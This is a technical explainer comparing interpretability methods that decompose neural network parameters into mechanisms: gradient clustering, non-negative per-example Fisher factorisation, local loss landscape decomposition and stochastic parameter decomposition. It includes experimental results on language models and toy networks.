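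The rescaling works because it changes each term to PᵀG(x)P, which is how a quadratic form changes with its coordinates. A change of the form S⁻¹MS could not give the 60° pair common blocks. Al-Dweik, Ghanam and colleagues (2022) prove in *Algorithms for Simultaneous Block Triangularization and Block Diagonalization of Sets of Matrices* that an invertible S gives a set of matrices common blocks in this way exactly when some matrix with at least two distinct eigenvalues commutes with all of them. Only multiples of the identity commute with both terms of the 60° pair, and these have just one distinct eigenvalue, so no such S exists.

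### Grouping inputs by gradient

Gradient clustering groups inputs instead of directions. It computes each input's gradient with respect to all the parameters and puts inputs with similar gradients in the same cluster. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) credit the idea to Eric Michaud, Samuel Marks and their colleagues. The method assumes that each input uses a single mechanism, which Michaud and colleagues call monogenic behaviour.

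If each input uses only one mechanism, overlap between mechanisms does no harm. The gradients in the pentagon example form five tight clusters (or ten, if they can point either way along each line). If some inputs use two mechanisms, each pair would need its own cluster, and a hundred mechanisms can form 4,950 pairs. With fewer clusters, the inputs that use both mechanisms in a pair join an existing cluster and pull its centre towards the other mechanism.

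Earlier researchers applied gradient clustering only to text where the model predicts the next token correctly and with little uncertainty. Matena and Raffel argue that this restriction favours simple linguistic behaviours. A sentence with several plausible continuations probably involves at least one mechanism for each.

### Non-negative factorisation

Matena and Raffel's own method, non-negative per-example Fisher factorisation (NPEFF), lets an input use several mechanisms. They first posted it in 2023 and have since revised the paper with newer models. For a softmax classifier, the Fisher matrix of one input is the per-input term G(x), and NPEFF approximates each one as

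G(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Each component hⱼ is a direction in parameter space that all inputs share, and the weight Wᵢⱼ is how much input i uses it. The fit minimises the squared differences between the entries of the two sides, summed over all inputs.

Rotated sets of directions no longer fit equally well. In the 60° example, the true mechanisms fit perfectly, but the two eigenvectors of Ḡ don't. An input that uses only v₁ gets weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the eigenvectors, but its matrix also has a cross term between them. A weighted sum of their outer products can't represent this term, which accounts for 37.5% of the matrix's squared size.

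Because the weights cannot be negative, an exact fit to an input whose matrix is vvᵀ can only use components parallel to v. Any other component would add curvature in a direction where vvᵀ has none, and nothing could cancel it. Given enough components, an exact fit to the pentagon data therefore returns all five directions, even though they lie in a plane.

If a network with one output uses two mechanisms equally, the gradient is v₁ + v₂. Its outer product contains cross terms that no combination of v₁v₁ᵀ and v₂v₂ᵀ can produce, so NPEFF would need a third component to fit the pair exactly, just as clustering would. The cross terms disappear if the mechanisms have orthogonal effects on several outputs, so NPEFF should work better for mechanisms that favour different predictions than for mechanisms that favour the same one.

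The fitting procedure alternates between two updates. The first multiplies each weight Wᵢⱼ by the input's true curvature along hⱼ divided by the current approximation's curvature along hⱼ. A weight grows when the approximation has too little curvature in that direction, shrinks when it has too much, and never becomes negative. The second update moves the components a small step down the gradient of the error. Matena and Raffel run 1,000 steps of the second update alone before adding the first, because badly placed components send the weights to zero, and multiplying a zero weight leaves it at zero.

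They also scale every G(x) to the same size, because a few atypical inputs with large matrices would otherwise dominate the fit. The scaling removes much of the effect of confidence, so a two-class prediction made with probability 0.99 counts as much as one made with probability 0.5. It does not correct the dilution of rarely used mechanisms.

For a model with 360 million parameters, G(x) would have about 10¹⁷ entries. NPEFF instead stores a few long vectors whose outer products add up to G(x), and compresses each to between 8,192 and 16,192 numbers by multiplying it by a sparse random matrix. This approximately preserves the dot products between vectors. The coefficients in both updates depend only on dot products, so the compressed fit should give nearly the same weights. To turn a compressed component back into a direction in the full parameter space, Matena and Raffel assume that the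 direction has few large entries and apply compressed sensing, which recovers sparse vectors from a small number of measurements.

### The same gradients, averaged or kept separate

Matena and Raffel also test G-NPEFF, a version that needs less computation. It replaces G(x) with ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. With two classes, G(x) and ggᵀ are multiples of the same rank-one matrix, so they are identical after scaling. With more classes, ggᵀ omits most of what G(x) contains about the other predictions.

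One of their baselines shows what happens when the same gradients are averaged. Let M be a matrix with one scaled gradient in each of its m rows. Its singular value decomposition (SVD) is M = UΣVᵀ, and the baseline takes the leading columns of V as its components. Since

MᵀM = Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ = VΣ²Vᵀ,

those columns are the eigenvectors of the averaged outer product MᵀM/m. With two classes this average is Ḡ, apart from the scaling of each input. With more classes it is only a stand-in for Ḡ.

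The main experiments use SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, on four tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence (SST2), choosing a question's topic (Yahoo Answers), recognising what a user wants (CLINC150) and answering trivia questions (TriviaQA). To test a component, Matena and Raffel take the 16 inputs that use it most. They remove most of the overlap between its direction and the other components, then move the model's weights along that direction. Finally, they divide the average change in predictions on those 16 inputs, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, by the average change on random inputs, so a ratio of 1 would mean no selectivity.

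| Task | Possible answers | NPEFF | G-NPEFF | Gradient clustering | SVD on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 16.5 | 16.9 | 3.79 | 5.55 |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 14.2 | 4.48 |
| CLINC150 | 151 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 2.34 |
| TriviaQA | whole vocabulary | 45.1 | 51.1 | 33.0 | 3.95 |

G-NPEFF's components are about 3 times as selective as the eigenvectors on SST2 and 13 times as selective on TriviaQA. The comparison gives SVD an advantage, because each of its figures is the best result from three ways of choosing a component's top inputs. On SST2 and Yahoo Answers, those inputs also had larger Fisher matrices than random inputs, so many perturbations would change their predictions more. The gap also appeared in the older GPT2 Medium, where the ratios were 37.0 for G-NPEFF and 14.7 for SVD on SST2, and 30.6 and 5.40 on Yahoo Answers.

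Another measure is the percentage of components whose top 16 inputs all receive the same prediction:

| Task | NPEFF | G-NPEFF | Gradient clustering | SVD on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 100.0 | 19.9 |
| Yahoo Answers | 35.7 | 94.7 | 99.9 | 1.1 |
| CLINC150 | 22.9 | 87.1 | 96.9 | 9.4 |
| TriviaQA | 27.4 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 5.6 |

Gradient clustering scores near 100% on three tasks, probably because the gradients it groups depend on the predicted answer, so a high percentage isn't necessarily good. Matena and Raffel put more weight on components whose top inputs share a true label but not a prediction, since these must reflect something other than the model's final answer. On CLINC150, such components make up 20.5% of the total for NPEFF, 1.8% for G-NPEFF, 0.2% for SVD and none for clustering. On SST2, where NPEFF and G-NPEFF receive identical matrices, they make up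 15.0% and 14.6% respectively, against 1.4% for SVD.

Averaging explains part of the gap between G-NPEFF and the eigenvectors, because it causes the rotation ambiguity and the mixing at near-equal eigenvalues described earlier. The perturbation test picks components at random from the first 512 to 2,048, and many of those probably come from the part of the spectrum where eigenvalues are close together.

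Other differences may explain the rest. An input's coefficient along an eigenvector can be negative, so an eigenvector may represent a contrast between two kinds of input. Moving the weights along it then affects both kinds. Non-negative coefficients rule out such contrasts and tend to be sparse. Compressed sensing also favours sparse directions, and eigenvectors that mix many mechanisms are probably less sparse.

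Signs matter even more in another experiment. Matena and Raffel built a classifier for SST2 by adding up the weights of the components whose top inputs mostly shared each true label. It reached 88.6% accuracy with G-NPEFF and 65.3% with SVD. (The model itself scored 63.8%, or 91.6% with six worked examples in its prompt.) Adding up weights suits components that can only count toward a label, so this result is weak evidence about averaging.

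Keeping the gradients separate isn't enough on its own. Gradient clustering keeps them separate, but it was more selective than the eigenvectors on three tasks and less selective on SST2. To isolate the effect of averaging, a researcher could apply independent component analysis to the gradients within the span of the leading eigenvectors and repeat the perturbation test. If this rotation raised the ratios to near G-NPEFF's, the rotation ambiguity would explain most of the gap.

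NPEFF's components seem to correspond to recognisable kinds of input. One component responds to questions about losing weight quickly, and another to questions about the year in which a famous person died. Human judges found a theme in the top inputs of 78% of components on Yahoo Answers and 90% on TriviaQA, compared with 3% and 1% of random groups. Matena and Raffel acknowledge that a shared theme doesn't show what algorithm the model runs.

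### Sparse gradients between pairs of outputs

Chrisman and colleagues look for sparse directions in a different set of gradients. The gradient of the difference between a network's output and itself is zero, so their method, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), compares the output f(x) with the output y on another random input. With squared loss, the gradient of this difference is J(x)ᵀ(f(x) − y). Averaging the outer product of this gradient over many y gives J(x)ᵀK(x)J(x), where K(x) is the mean outer product of f(x) − y. This is the per-input term with K in place of H.

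L3D learns one matrix that turns a gradient into a list of coefficients, one per direction, and another that turns the list back into a gradient. In between, it keeps only the largest coefficients, usually 10% of those in a batch, and sets the rest to zero. The directions don't have to be perpendicular, and the coefficients can be negative. L3D therefore relies on sparsity instead of the non-negativity that NPEFF uses.

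The most relevant test uses a network whose mechanisms share weights. The network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and few inputs are on at once. It learns to multiply its input vector by a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. Each input's contribution to the outputs is one mechanism, and many inputs use the same weights out of the hidden neurons. L3D found ten directions, each strongly corresponding to one input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%. Chrisman and colleagues then estimated the matrix entries by tracing the weights along each direction. Up to scale, the estimates agreed closely with the true entries (r² = 0.92).

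The results were weaker on harder problems. For a network that squares each of its five inputs, the error was 32%, even though each direction matched the right input. Part of that error comes from the 10% setting, which, with five directions, allows only half a direction per input. Moving the weights along one direction still mainly changed the matching output.

On one attention block of TinyStories-8M, a language model trained on simple children's stories, the error was 40% with 100 directions. This error is a ratio of lengths, so about 16% of the squared length was left unexplained. Many of the directions looked meaningful, such as one that affected the word "you" after "Thank". On a block of MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, the error was only 23%, but 40% of the directions were never used and many of the rest were harder to interpret. Chrisman and colleagues did little tuning on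 either model and describe the results as mainly qualitative.

### What the methods cost

Simultaneous block diagonalisation takes the most computation, because the commuting matrix A has D² unknown entries. Panahi and colleagues avoid storing the full system of equations, but each step of their method still takes on the order of D³ operations per matrix, or 10¹⁸ for a million parameters. In practice a researcher would have to work on a small part of the network or a compressed version of it.

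For NPEFF, computing the matrices takes longer than factorising them. Matena and Raffel report about 3.5 seconds per Yahoo Answers question, so 100,000 questions would take four days on a single graphics processor, though the work is easy to split across several. The factorisation took a little over three hours. Computing activations for the same questions would take about 20 minutes. Compression does little harm. On SST2, reducing each vector to 1,024 numbers gave about the same percentages of same-prediction and same-label components as reducing it to 65,536.

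The factorisation is also non-convex, so different random starting points can lead to different solutions. With 512 components on SST2, the best-matching components from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 between their directions and only 0.61 between their weights on the inputs. With 32 components, the figures were 0.93 and 0.83. The overall statistics hardly changed between runs, but a researcher interpreting a particular component should check that it also appears in other runs.

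Neither NPEFF nor L3D determines how many mechanisms there are. On SST2, the share of squared size that NPEFF left unexplained on new inputs fell steadily from 0.54 with 32 components to 0.36 with 2,048, with no obvious place to stop. As the number of components grows, general ones split into several specific ones. Matena and Raffel treat the number as a choice of granularity, which is reasonable for describing behaviour but means that counting NPEFF components doesn't tell us how many mechanisms there are.

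Both methods also rely on derivatives at the network's current weights, but in their perturbation tests the directions stayed useful for larger steps. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that local derivatives work so well because large models have more parameters than they need, and warn that other ways of training might remove this advantage.

### Removing parts instead of nudging them

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) avoids this reliance by removing parts of the network. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces that sum to the original. For each input, small trained networks assign each piece a causal importance between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalises any resulting change in the network's output. A separate penalty pushes the importances towards zero. A piece can therefore have an importance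 of zero only if removing any amount of it, alone or together with other unimportant pieces, leaves the output nearly the same.

Removal and curvature can give different results. Suppose a two-class model predicts one class with probability 0.99, and a single mechanism supplies the entire logit difference of 4.6. Removing the mechanism lowers the probability to 0.5, a divergence of 0.64, but the quadratic form predicts only 0.10. Curvature can also be nonzero when there is no mechanism to remove. If a = 0 in the two-parameter model, an input with only x₁ on still has curvature 1 along a.

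SPD's results also depend on the researcher's choices, such as how strongly to penalize importance. In the earlier test case with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, a moderate penalty split the output matrix into 50 pieces that all acted together as one large mechanism. Too strong a penalty split the matrix into roughly one piece per input. Each piece also lies in a single layer, so a researcher has to group the pieces that belong to the same mechanism. This is easy in toy models with a known answer, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* leaves the general problem to later work.

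Christensen and Smith ran into another difficulty when they applied SPD to GPT-2-small using only two sentences. With so little data, most pieces were not needed, and training could use them to build a new, simpler computation instead of describing the model's own. To prevent this, they replaced only a random subset of layers at a time, so that each piece had to work alongside the original weights. They ended up with 96 active pieces. When they suppressed the pieces for a golfer's sport, the model could still name that golfer when asked about golf, so the edit affected only one direction of the association. The 2026 study by Braun and colleagues, described earlier, applies the same kind of pieces to a much larger share of a language model's behaviour.

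The clearest contrast between removal and curvature comes from a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon, and then reconstructs them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) inserts a two-by-two identity matrix between these two steps, so all five features pass through the same four weights. SPD split the compression matrix into five pieces, one for each feature. It could have used twenty pieces for the identity matrix but used only two, and nearly every input needs both of them.

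The per-input terms would give five directions for those same four weights, one for each feature. When only feature k is on, the gradient of its output with respect to the inserted matrix is wₖwₖᵀ, where wₖ is the feature's direction in the plane. Five pieces of the form 0.4wₖwₖᵀ, with each wₖ of length 1, would also add up to the identity. But each would pass on only 40% of its own feature's signal, so every input would need all five, and SPD's objective favors two pieces over five. Whether the inserted matrix contains one mechanism or five depends on whether the researcher wants to predict the effects of small weight changes or to find parts the network can do without.
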